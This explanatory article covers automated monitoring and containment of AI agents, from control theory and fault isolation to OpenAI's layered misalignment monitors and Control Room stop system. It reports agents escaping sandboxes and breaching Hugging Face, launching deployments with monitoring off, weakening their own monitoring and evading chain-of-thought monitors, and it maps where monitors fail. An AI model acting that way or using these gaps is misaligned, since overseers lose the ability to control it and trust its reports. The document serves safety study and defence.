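# Automated monitoring, diagnosis and repair of AI systems, and the limits of machine self-repair

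## What is a closed oversight loop, and what are its parts?

A closed oversight loop is software that monitors another system, checks whether something has gone wrong, and changes how that system runs. The loop is closed if the change happens automatically, without a person having to read an alert and decide what to do. Operators have used such loops on servers and networks for decades. AI developers now use them on AI models, which often work too fast and produce too much for people to check each step.

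A closed oversight loop has up to three components. A monitor decides whether something is wrong, a diagnoser decides what caused it, and a repairer chooses and applies a correction. One program can do all three jobs, and a loop can run without a diagnoser.

### An agent that pays invoices twice

Suppose a company uses an AI agent (an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps) to pay supplier invoices. The agent reads each invoice from a mailbox, matches it to a purchase order and sends a payment order to the bank. This works well for months, but then the agent starts paying about one in fifty invoices twice.

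The loop starts with detection. The monitor needs data that double payments would change, and a standard to compare it with. The agent's own messages may not help, since each payment looks normal on its own. The payment ledger is better, checked against the rule that each invoice gets one payment. That rule has to be applied carefully, because some suppliers bill in instalments under a single invoice number.

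Diagnosis requires more information than detection. It requires knowing how the parts depend on one another and what changed recently, and having records detailed enough to distinguish the possible causes. For example, the ledger would look the same whether the agent was retrying after slow replies from the bank or the mailbox was delivering some emails twice.

To choose a correction, the repairer needs a list of the actions it can take and some estimate of what each would do and how much effort or disruption it would involve. Switching off retries takes little effort, but it won't help if the mailbox is causing the problem. To carry out the correction, the repairer needs authority over the agent's settings or its bank credentials, and up-to-date information on which payments are in progress when the change takes effect.

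The last stage is verifying recovery, which requires a test of health and enough time to distinguish a working correction from luck. This is easy to do badly, and a loop that closes the case after an hour without errors will often be wrong. For example, if a fault duplicates one payment in fifty at random, there is a 36% chance (0.98^50) that the next fifty payments will be clean even if the correction does nothing. It takes about 150 clean payments in a row to bring that chance below 5%.

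### Feedback, sign and delay

The five stages rely on feedback, which engineers understood long before software. A University of Illinois lecture on control cites the governor that James Watt patented in 1788 to regulate the speed of steam engines. A thermostat works on the same principle. The household picks a set point, say 20 degrees. A sensor measures the room's temperature, a controller compares the reading with the set point, and an actuator (the heater) warms the room, which changes the next reading. In the invoice loop, the set point is one payment per invoice, the sensor is whatever reads the ledger, and the actuator is the switch that changes the agent's settings.

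Teaching material from Caltech defines feedback as a connection in which each of two or more systems influences the other, and it names stability as a key issue in design. A simple temperature controller shows why. Once a minute, it changes the room's temperature by exactly the deviation it reads. If the room is 2 degrees too cold and the reading is fresh, the room reaches its set point in one minute. If the sign is reversed, so that the controller cools a cold room, the deviation doubles every minute, to 4 degrees, then 8, then 16.

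If the sign is restored but each reading is two minutes old, the controller correctly adds 2 degrees in the first minute. It then adds 2 more in each of the next two minutes because the old readings still show a cold room, leaving the room 4 degrees too warm. By the eighth minute the room is 8 degrees too cold, and the swings keep widening. They would die out if the controller corrected less than about 62% of the deviation each time, but recovery would be slower.

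Both mistakes can occur in the invoice case. Suppose the repairer responds to unconfirmed payments by allowing more retries. If retries cause the duplicates, this correction has the wrong sign. The monitor reports more duplicates, and the repairer raises the retry limit again. To see the effect of delay, suppose the ledger updates only overnight, but the repairer tightens a duplicate filter every hour until the ledger shows no duplicates. The first tightening may have been enough, and by morning the filter may be rejecting genuine invoices.

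### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults, which ordinary speech mixes up. A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error.

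Suppose the fault is a missing check for payment orders already sent. For months it is dormant, meaning that it causes no error. Then the bank's replies slow down and two orders for one invoice sit in the agent's queue, which is an error. It becomes a failure when the supplier receives the money twice. If a clerk notices the second order and deletes it, the error never becomes a failure. A monitor that reads the queue can therefore raise the alarm before any money moves, while one that reads the ledger cannot.

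The words "adjudged or hypothesized" make the fault partly a matter of judgement. A person or program has to decide where to stop tracing backwards. The missing check, the slow bank and the decision to launch the agent without a trial period could each be judged the fault, and each points to a different correction. The chain also runs forwards: Laprie, in *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems*, draws it as a sequence in which a failure goes on to cause further faults. For example, the double payment is a failure of the agent and then a fault in the company's cash forecast.

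### Containment and repair

Containment means stopping or restricting a system to prevent harm, without removing the fault. Repair is a change meant to remove the fault. The company can freeze the agent's bank credentials within a minute of the first duplicate payment, without knowing why the duplicates happen. The freeze works just as well whether the cause is a retry bug, a doubled email or a thief with the agent's password. But no supplier gets paid during the freeze, and the duplicates resume when the credentials are restored. Milder forms of containment include capping the size of each payment or requiring a person's approval for any second payment to the same supplier within a week.

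Containment is the more dependable half of the loop because it does not depend on diagnosis. Avizienis and colleagues describe maintenance in which engineers first isolate a design fault with a workaround or patch and finish removing it later. In their account, removing a fault involves checking the system, diagnosing the fault, correcting it, and checking again in case the correction did damage. Containment can also come before any failure. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes training models in sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with no live internet access, because the company cannot yet fully rely on the models' alignment to prevent harm. It adds that sandboxing alone is not enough for highly capable models.

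### IBM's autonomic computing

The plan to build whole loops into ordinary software dates from 2001, when IBM argued that computing systems were approaching the limits of what people could manage. Its research head, Paul Horn, borrowed the name autonomic computing from the autonomic nervous system, which governs heart rate and body temperature without conscious attention. Kephart and Chess, also at IBM, then set out the architecture in *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (2003). Their design attaches an "autonomic manager" to each managed element, such as a printer, a database or an entire service. The manager monitors the element, analyses what it finds, plans a response and executes the plan, and all four functions use shared knowledge. Engineers abbreviate this to MAPE-K.

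The four functions do not match the five stages of the invoice example exactly. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the analysis step as determining whether the system is meeting its goals and, if not, evaluating options for adapting it. This does not require finding the cause of the problem. There is also no separate function for verification, which happens in the next round of monitoring. Kephart and Chess acknowledged that an element whose supplier performs badly may skip diagnosis and simply find another supplier.

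Their worked example is an accounting system. An upgrade installs five new modules, and within minutes automatic tests find faulty output in three of them. The system immediately returns to its old version, which is called a rollback. After the rollback, a diagnoser uses log files and a map of which modules depend on which to infer which of the three caused the problem, and sends a report to a human developer. The rollback is a repair because it takes the defective code out of service, but it requires knowing only that the trouble arrived with the upgrade. Since the faulty module hasn't yet been identified, the rollback removes the harmless new modules too.

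Kephart and Chess expected people to hand over control gradually. Automated functions would first collect information for administrators, then advise them, and only later act on lower-level decisions. They also foresaw two problems that are still relevant. A loop acts on the goals people give it, so it magnifies any mistakes in those goals, and such mistakes are hard to trace. When many elements adapt to one another at once, the whole system can become unstable even if nothing outside it changes.

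The standard design keeps the manager separate from the managed system so that engineers can develop and verify it independently. *Self-Healing Visual Recovery for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Camera-Only Visual Odometry* (2026) describes a small, cheap robot whose loop runs inside its ordinary control cycle, because a separate manager would add too much delay.

### When the watched system is a language model

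A monitor can check a database's output against the database's specification. A language model, the kind of AI model behind most current agents, has no complete specification. Nobody can test a model in every environment it might meet, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges, so developers rely on proxies from narrower tests. For example, the instruction "pay valid invoices promptly" leaves unclear whether a corrected copy of an old invoice is a duplicate, and the agent and the monitor may interpret it differently.

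Outputs also vary from run to run. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest from mid-2026, on two sets of tasks. Each task was run five times, with the models' deliberate randomness set to zero where possible. If an agent succeeds at a task in a fraction p of its runs, the paper's consistency score for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Scores were low across all the models, including recent ones that solve far more tasks. In the simulated customer-service jobs, incorrect charges and refunds were the most common violation, so the invoice agent is a fairly realistic example.

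*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) attributes such variation to randomness during execution, ambiguity in the task, and changes in the agent's strategy from run to run. This is a problem for a loop because replaying a failure may not reproduce it. An engineer who reruns the doubled invoice may see it processed correctly, and a repairer can mistake a similar chance success for a working fix.

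The monitor may also be a model. Li and colleagues collected proposals for using language models in every function of IBM's loop, from reading logs to planning and carrying out the response. OpenAI has described using a reasoning model to read users' reactions in real conversations, to detect that a model went wrong and diagnose how. Such a monitor can catch failures that nobody wrote a rule for, but it has no complete specification of its own, and its verdicts can vary. Avizienis and colleagues had already insisted that the mechanisms that protect a system themselves need protection against faults.

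### Rules, a second model, or the model itself

Designers can monitor a model with fixed rules. A rule might block any payment whose supplier, invoice number and amount match those of a payment from the past ninety days. People can read such a rule, test it and predict what it will do, and it takes almost no computing power to run. It will miss a duplicate whose invoice number contains a typo, because its author did not anticipate typos.

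A second model can monitor the first. It can read the invoices, notice that two with different numbers describe the same delivery, and check whether the agent's explanation makes sense. Often it also reads the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers or acts. This helps only to the extent that the chain of thought includes the relevant reasoning. OpenAI points out that a model is easier to monitor if it writes down its intention to cheat. Designers can also use an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity for signs of a given behaviour. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines a layered system with probes at the bottom and reviewing and investigating models above them.

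Combining fixed code with a language model is sensible, and people already do it. *VIGIL* (2025) puts a second, agent-like program in charge of maintaining a task agent. Fixed code applies the thresholds and selects the strategy, while a language model handles the broader reasoning and drafts the changes. One failure that motivated the design was a reminder agent that announced "Reminder set" before the system behind it had confirmed anything, which is similar to the invoice case.

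The arrangement that requires the fewest resources is a model monitoring itself, as when a coding agent reviews its own work before submitting it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested how this affects judgement by having ten models rate actions for correctness or risk. Sometimes the rating continued the conversation in which the model had acted, and sometimes a user presented the same action in a fresh conversation. Models tended to rate their own actions as safer and more correct when the conversation implied that they had taken them. Explicitly telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

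On code, they measured how well the ratings separated working patches from broken ones by AUROC, the chance that a random working patch is rated above a random broken one. The AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated the code in a fresh conversation and 0.89 when it rated the code in the same turn that produced it. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had leaked them itself earlier. More reasoning did not reliably help.

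The bias was much weaker, or absent, when models rated somebody else's work, so a developer who tests a self-monitor on a fixed set of examples will tend to overrate the monitor. Moving the check into a fresh conversation takes little effort and removes much of this bias, but it doesn't help if the model misreads an invoice in both conversations.

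## How are advanced AI models monitored and stopped today?

OpenAI has described its monitoring in enough detail for outsiders to trace how a suspicious session is handled, from the first alarm to the shutdown. It built the system in steps during 2026. In March, it added a monitor powered by GPT-5.4, one of its language models, to the coding agents its own staff use. AINews described this as one of the first real large-scale feedback loops between agents' behaviour and the infrastructure meant to keep them safe.

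By July, OpenAI also had a monitor for models that work on one task for a long time. According to OpenAI, it reviews the agent's whole trajectory (everything the agent has done so far) for signs that the agent is getting around a user's constraint or a safety boundary. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Reviewing the steps together can reveal a problem that no single step does. For example, the invoice agent's second payment looks suspicious only when compared with the first.

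That same month, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped the environment meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, OpenAI had no misalignment monitors running on the evaluations where the incident began. Misalignment here means behaviour the developer did not intend, such as deceiving people, acting without permission or manipulating a test. OpenAI then expanded its monitoring considerably.

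### Four layers, then a person

OpenAI described the expanded system on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. The system has four layers, and it uses little computing power on most activity and much more on the few cases that look suspicious.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes. OpenAI tunes them to flag as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) provides some evidence that probes can work. It reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (earning a high score in ways the designers did not intend), and probes that detect it. But researchers already know to look for reward hacking. OpenAI is still evaluating whether its probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment, so it also sends the next layer a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag.

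Some of the most important traffic skips the probes and goes directly to layer 1, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. This includes frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which the most advanced models learn by trial and reward, and all internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

Layer 1 is a model that reviews the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and use of tools. It has the same context the agent had when it acted, which helps it distinguish, for example, an agent that deleted files because the user asked from one that deleted them to hide a failed test.

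If the reviewer flags something, an investigating agent takes over in layer 2. It can read the monitored agent's full history, check what an evaluation was for, reconstruct the order of events, and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence. An evaluation's purpose can change the verdict, since an attempted break-in is normal behaviour in a hacking test as long as the target belongs to the test. OpenAI uses a security investigator to look for cases that may need intervention, such as an agent leaving its sandbox, and a separate alignment investigator to look for behaviour worth studying.

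Layer 3 applies to sensitive workloads. An automated investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other records before deciding whether to alert a person. This check is useful because the logs do not depend on the agent's account. If the transcript describes only edits to local files but the logs show a connection to an outside server, something is wrong, whatever the chain of thought contains.

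The last step is a human response. In August, OpenAI said that an alert pages its safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive. But Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) notes that only P0, the highest severity level, pages the security team immediately.

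### Why one monitor is not enough

An example with invented but plausible numbers shows what the layers are for. Suppose agents run 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad. A monitor screens them all and flags 95% of the bad sessions (its recall) and 1% of the good ones. It therefore flags 95 bad sessions and 9,999 good ones. The monitor classifies about 99% of sessions correctly, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong because bad sessions are so rare.

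If a second reviewer of the same quality reads only the flagged sessions, and its mistakes are independent of the screen's, it will flag about 90 of the 95 bad sessions and about 100 of the 9,999 good ones. That leaves people about 190 sessions to investigate instead of 10,094, and almost half of them are bad.

The reviewer reads only about 1% of the sessions, so it can use a hundred times as much computing power per session as the screen while only roughly doubling the total. Running the reviewer on every session would take a hundred times as much computing power as the screen alone.

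These gains depend heavily on the screen and the reviewer making independent errors. Suppose one in ten of the screen's false alarms comes from sessions that would fool any similar monitor, such as legitimate security work that looks like an attack. The reviewer would then wrongly flag all of these, about 1,000 good sessions, plus about 90 others by chance. If the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the screen, it removes none of the false alarms.

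| Arrangement | Bad sessions flagged | Good sessions flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Screen, then independent reviewer | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Same, but a tenth of false alarms fool both | 90 | 1,090 | 8% |
| Screen and reviewer make identical mistakes | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

A reviewer that reads only flagged sessions never sees the five bad sessions that the screen misses. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions helps, but mostly as a measurement. In the example, a 5% sample of the unflagged traffic contains about 49,500 sessions and has only a 23% chance of including any of the five. Over many millions of sessions, the sample would give a rough estimate of how much the screen misses.

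This measurement takes a lot of reviewing. The sample gives the reviewer about five times as many sessions to read as the flags do, and at a 1% false alarm rate it adds about 495 wrongly flagged sessions to the 100 above. Another independent stage of the same quality would leave about 86 bad sessions and 6 good ones flagged, which is one reason to have investigators check what the reviewer flags. If the reviewer tends to miss the same bad sessions as the screen, it will also clear those that turn up in the sample, making the screen look better than it is.

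The layers of OpenAI's system could realistically make the same mistakes, because the reviewer and the investigators are all language models and the agent's chain of thought is an important part of what they read. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest public model, the model evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests (thezvi, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). A misleading chain of thought could cause several layers to fail at once. Probes and network logs are less likely to fail for the same reason, because they provide different evidence.

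False alarms are a problem in practice too. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* summarises a study in which AI models caught about 98% of the reward hacking in logs of agents' work, but raised about 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches, so only about 40% of their flags were correct. That share would be much lower if the same auditors were looking for something much rarer.

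### Coverage, timing and cost

OpenAI extended its monitoring as its models improved. In August, it required monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* explains that, after tests on 7 August, the company could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "critical" level of cyber risk, at which a model can find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI then extended the requirement to all other use of Astra with tools.

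By late October, according to Diario TI, OpenAI was monitoring every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-use environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. It also monitored all internal Codex traffic and most workloads of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, an older model.

Help Net Security reports several cases in which an agent that OpenAI was monitoring launched a new deployment with monitoring turned off.

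The reviewer checks even covered agents only at intervals. For frontier reinforcement learning and internal Codex traffic, it runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. An agent can do a great deal within one turn, and NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart. If misbehaviour starts at a random moment between two such checks, the average wait for the next check is up to 15 minutes, plus the time the review takes.

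In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models. If 1,000 chips are running monitored agents, the monitors need about 200 more. The overhead varies substantially between workloads, and the estimate predates the description of the four layers by two months.

### Control Room

Detecting misbehaviour is of limited use if nobody can stop it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* introduced a central system that tracks model workloads across the company's research infrastructure and can stop them by withholding the model's output.

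*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how Control Room manages a job's access to models. When a researcher starts a job, such as an evaluation or a training experiment, the job requests a unique identifier from Control Room. Every job that runs agents also needs an approved safety case, a documented argument that the work is safe enough to do. Each time the job requests model output, it sends its identifier to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job still has permission. To stop the job, a person or a monitor sends Control Room a termination request with that identifier, and the engine refuses the job's later requests.

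The check is in the inference engine because researchers write their own job code and change it constantly. A stop button in that code would work only if each researcher had installed it correctly. OpenAI has far fewer inference engines, and they are more uniform. A job with a bug in its shutdown code can keep running after a stop, but it can't get any more output from the model.

Output can continue for up to 35 seconds after the instruction. OpenAI attributes this delay to a cache, which temporarily stores recent answers so that Control Room does not have to process every permission request afresh. An engine that has just received permission for a job can keep using that answer until it expires. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

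If Control Room itself goes down, the engines deny every request. An outage therefore halts all the research that depends on the system, but nobody can escape a stop by disabling Control Room, because doing so would also cut off their own job. The remaining loophole is an engine started without Control Room. Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* reports that OpenAI continuously runs agents and scripts to find such engines, whether someone started them by mistake or on purpose.

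Clubic also reports that, in sufficiently serious cases, OpenAI lets the monitoring model stop a job without waiting for a person. In other cases a person decides, so only the automatic stop is a fully closed loop.

The 35-second limit applies only from when the stop instruction reaches Control Room, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. It does not include the time needed to detect misbehavior and decide to intervene, and both steps can take much longer. OpenAI has not published how often it has used Control Room or how many jobs it has stopped because of false alarms, and no independent body has published a test of the 35-second limit.

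### What customers get

Control Room covers research, not the models OpenAI serves to the public. Developers who build on OpenAI's models through its API (the interface their programs use to send requests to a model) get a different monitor. Its documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, clearly states the monitor's limits.

The monitor checks whether an agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when a mistake could do serious harm, such as when the agent is transferring sensitive data or making destructive changes. It reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a conversation. A flag means that someone should review the agent's actions, but it does not establish that the agent disobeyed or that the user broke a rule. OpenAI tells developers to keep their own safeguards, including human approval for consequential actions.

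Whether the monitor can stop an agent depends on how the developer connects to the model. With OpenAI's Responses API, it can block further work if the connection preserves the conversation so that the system can recognise when it continues. If it doesn't, the monitor can alert the developer but does not automatically stop the agent. Requests through the Chat Completions API get no misalignment monitoring, although other safety checks still apply.

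The monitor also works asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for its result before acting. If the invoice agent used this API, a duplicate payment could reach the bank before the monitor flagged it. The stop would prevent the next payment but would not recover the money. OpenAI states that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions.

An alert that reports a successful block means only that the system registered the block. Developers have to check their own records to find out whether the agent stopped. OpenAI also tells them not to retry blocked work automatically. A program that treats the stop as an ordinary network error might otherwise send the same work again.

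### The replay and the September run

OpenAI has two main pieces of evidence that its monitoring would work in a real emergency. For one, it replayed the Hugging Face incident by running its current monitors on the recorded behaviour of the July agents. In this replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems.

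That margin is encouraging. Even if the alert had taken ten times as long, staff would still have had about a day to respond. But OpenAI built the system after the incident, knowing what had happened, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation of the test. Live agents might also change their behaviour after an intervention, which a recording can't show. The replay tests only the alert, not how quickly people would have believed it.

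The September training run is better evidence because it was a real event. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a research model in training gained limited internet access on 20 September from an environment that should have been isolated. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

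OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, but it didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes the company as saying that this led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Staff shut the run down manually about two and a half hours later. Under the rule OpenAI had described in August, they should have paused it after 30 minutes unless they could show the alert was false.

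The monitor worked, and most of the delay came afterwards. An automatic stop that fails silently can be worse than none, since people may wait for it or assume the run is acceptable because it hasn't been stopped. Control Room would have made the stop fast and reliable, but people would still have had to decide whether to stop, unless the case was serious enough for the monitor to act alone.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days while it strengthened containment. By November, it was also using teams of its strongest models to test that containment continuously. The models tried to reach the live internet, cross security boundaries or contact agents they should not be able to reach.

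Two planned assessments may provide outside evidence about monitoring. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, will assess the monitoring of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, will have access to flagged behaviours and records of interventions. It will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers and, if so, whether existing safeguards would detect it.

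### Anthropic's self-assessment

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published a monitor that looks for misuse, meaning people trying to use the model to cause harm, whereas OpenAI's layers mainly look for agents that go wrong on their own. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the monitor, which relies on the same model that took part in the conversation. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation. Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, whether Claude refused, and how urgently a person should look at the conversation, with one sentence of explanation.

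This requires little extra computing power. Claude has already processed the conversation and still has the results in memory, so it needs to read only the new instruction and write a few words. A separate reviewer would have to process the whole conversation again. The assessments should also improve as the models do.

On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged as potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for harmful conversations that both miss. Since June, self-assessment has also revealed large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had not identified.

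False positives would again be a serious problem if this were the only layer. With 100 bad conversations in a million, a monitor with these rates would flag 78 bad ones and 9,999 good ones, so a priority score is useful. Anthropic uses self-assessment as one layer among several.

Khullar and colleagues found that models judge themselves leniently in this same arrangement, where a model is asked about a conversation it has just taken part in. That bias may matter less here, because the main question is what the user wanted. It could still matter if Claude helped with something harmful and then had to judge whether the request was harmful. For an agent that misbehaves without a bad request from a user, this kind of self-assessment would be a weaker safeguard than a separate reviewer.

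### What contains and what repairs

Almost everything that happens automatically in these systems is monitoring or containment. Monitoring uses probes, reviewers and self-assessment to check whether something looks wrong. Containment includes pausing a session, blocking an API conversation and cutting off a job, as Control Room does. It stops the model without repairing it, so the model may do the same thing again if someone restarts the job.

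OpenAI's investigating agents do part of the diagnosis by reconstructing what happened and in what order. But a correct sequence of events does not explain why the model acted that way. In October, OpenAI could describe step by step how two of its coding agents had weakened their own monitoring, but it had no satisfying explanation for why they did it.

People do most of the repair. When OpenAI's staff found that models were getting worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, they trained a model to remember them better, and OpenAI reports that this kept it aligned for longer. This was a repair because it changed the model to remove a suspected cause of misalignment. By contrast, the tighter isolation after the September run made the sandbox harder to leave but did not reduce the model's tendency to try to leave it.

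Monitoring contributes to repair indirectly. OpenAI tracks how often its monitors raise flags during training, and uses the results to investigate how training contributes to bad behaviour and to decide whether to continue, modify or pause a run. Containment can hinder this work because, as OpenAI acknowledges, safeguards that block an action also limit what it can learn about what the model would have done without them.

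## Why can a system detect a fault without knowing its cause?

Diagnosing a fault usually takes more information than detecting it, because detection only requires telling a faulty system from a healthy one, while diagnosis requires ruling out every other fault that could have produced the same symptoms. For example, a company can be certain that its AI agent is paying invoices twice and still not know what to repair. Control engineers call the two tasks fault detection and fault isolation. They developed the theory for physical machinery, but it also applies to software.

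### Residuals and signatures

A residual is an observed value minus the value expected of a healthy system. *Isolation and Localization of Unknown Faults Using Neural Network-Based Residuals* (2019) writes it as r = y − ŷ, where y is a sensor reading and ŷ is a model's prediction. If the model predicts 50 centimetres of water in a tank and the sensor reads 47, the residual is −3. Noise keeps real residuals from being exactly zero, as Travé-Massuyès and Wotawa point out in *Bridging Hardware and Software Diagnosis* (2024). Engineers therefore use a statistical test to decide whether a residual is too large to be noise, and record a 1 if it is and a 0 if it isn't.

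Suppose the invoice agent's double payments have three possible causes. In F1, the bank pays but the payment tool times out before the confirmation arrives, so the agent retries. In F2, the feed of incoming invoices contains duplicate records, and the agent pays both. In F3, the agent loses its list of paid invoices and pays some of them again.

The company runs three checks on each invoice. The payment check counts the payments in the ledger and subtracts the one it expects. The time-out check counts the time-outs in the payment tool's log, where it expects none. The feed check counts the invoice's records in the feed and again subtracts one. A fault's signature is the pattern of residuals it sets off:

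| Check | F1: time-out and retry | F2: duplicate records | F3: lost list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double payment | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Logged time-out | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Duplicate record | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table's columns are the signatures (1,1,0), (1,0,1) and (1,0,0). Engineers call such a table a fault signature matrix. To diagnose a double payment, they look for a column that matches the pattern they observe.

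### Detectable and isolable faults

A fault is detectable if its signature is not all zeros, and isolable if no other candidate has the same signature. With all three checks running, the company can detect and isolate all three faults.

If the company uses only the payment check, all three faults have the signature (1), so it can detect each fault but cannot isolate any of them, however it analyses the ledger. If it keeps only the other two checks, it can isolate F1 and F2, but F3 has the signature (0,0) and goes unnoticed.

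*Fault Detection and Isolation Tools (FDITOOLS) User's Guide* (2017) explains that engineers can check detectability one fault at a time, whereas isolability depends on the whole set of candidate faults. A fault can therefore stop being isolable even though the system hasn't changed. Suppose somebody remembers that a clerk occasionally pays urgent invoices by hand, which produces (1,0,0), just as F3 does. F3 is then no longer isolable, and earlier diagnoses of it were just as doubtful, although nobody knew that at the time.

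Travé-Massuyès and Wotawa give a physical example with two connected water tanks, a pump, a controller, six sensors and four tests. Four tests allow 15 signatures that are not all zeros, enough for each of the ten components to have its own, but the components have only eight different signatures between them. A broken controller is isolable because it is the only fault that sets off the third test and no others. A fault in the second tank has the same signature as a fault in the sensor on its outflow valve, so a technician would have to check which one had failed.

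Tests can also reveal a bug in ordinary code without showing which line caused it. In another example, a bug in one line of a short program makes one of six tests fail. A standard method scores each line by how closely its use coincides with failing tests. The faulty line ties with two correct lines for most suspicious, because every test that runs one of them runs all three.

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, 2026) sets up this situation in simulated AI agent workflows. One of nine components picks a reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until a later step follows the reference and updates that record, and a final check catches the mistake. When five language models were given logs containing only the fields that common logging standards cover, they scored at least 99.5% on detecting failures but named the originating step at most 0.5% of the time. They nearly always identified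 the visible symptom as the cause instead.

The main information missing from the logs was which reference each component had chosen. When Zhu and Pu removed only this from otherwise complete logs, no model ever found the origin of the fault. They also built pairs of runs with different origins but identical logs, so the only justified answer was that the evidence was insufficient. On the more detailed of these logs, two of the five models named a single origin every time.

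Real failures also often start well before they become visible. *AgentTether* (2026) examined 78 failed runs of a simulated banking agent and found that the first violated step came before the final failure in 62 of them. The median gap was four required steps.

### Two faults at once

Suppose F1 and F3 are both present. Each check responds if either fault would set it off, so (1,1,0) and (1,0,0) combine to give (1,1,0), which is the signature of F1 alone. A diagnoser will name F1, which is correct but misses F3. The repairer then switches off retries, but some double payments continue because the agent is still losing its list. This can look like a failed repair, and if the repairer responds by switching retries back on, it will restore F1.

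One remedy is to give each fault a check that responds to nothing else. *Fault detection and diagnosis* (2019) calls this strong isolability and notes that it lets engineers isolate any number of simultaneous faults. The company could add a check that yesterday's entries are still on the agent's list today. Together with the time-out and feed checks, this would give every combination of the three faults its own pattern of results. The company should keep the payment check too, because it is the only one likely to respond to a cause nobody has thought of.

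Matching signatures relies on two assumptions, which Cordier, Dague and colleagues state in *A comparative analysis of AI and control theory approaches to model-based diagnosis*. The first is that a fault always triggers every check it can affect. If the payment tool fails to log a time-out, F1 produces (1,0,0) and the diagnoser wrongly identifies the lost list as the cause. The second is that faults never cancel each other out. A check on the day's total spending will miss a £500 invoice paid twice if the agent also skips a different £500 invoice.

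Whether a fault is detectable can also depend on what the system is doing. *Diagnosis of Switching Systems using Hybrid Bond Graph* (2013) describes a fault that no test can detect until the system enters a different operating mode. F1 likewise stays dormant while the bank replies promptly.

### The same example with probabilities

In a signature, each check is either certain to respond to a fault or certain not to. In practice, a bank sometimes times out for unrelated reasons, and logs lose entries. Probabilities can represent this uncertainty.

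First consider detection. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has one of the three faults today. The payment check raises an alarm on 95% of days with a fault, whichever fault it is, and on 0.01% of days without one. An alarm then raises the chance of a fault from 1% to about 99%:

0.01 × 0.95 / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.99

Suppose past experience shows that, when exactly one fault is present, it is F1 with probability 0.5, F2 with probability 0.3 and F3 with probability 0.2. To update these priors, the diagnoser multiplies each one by the likelihood, which is the probability of the new evidence if that cause is the true one, and rescales the results to add up to 1. An alarm makes it nearly certain that there is a fault, but does not help identify which one. Its likelihood is 0.95 for every cause, so the rescaling cancels it out and the probabilities remain 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

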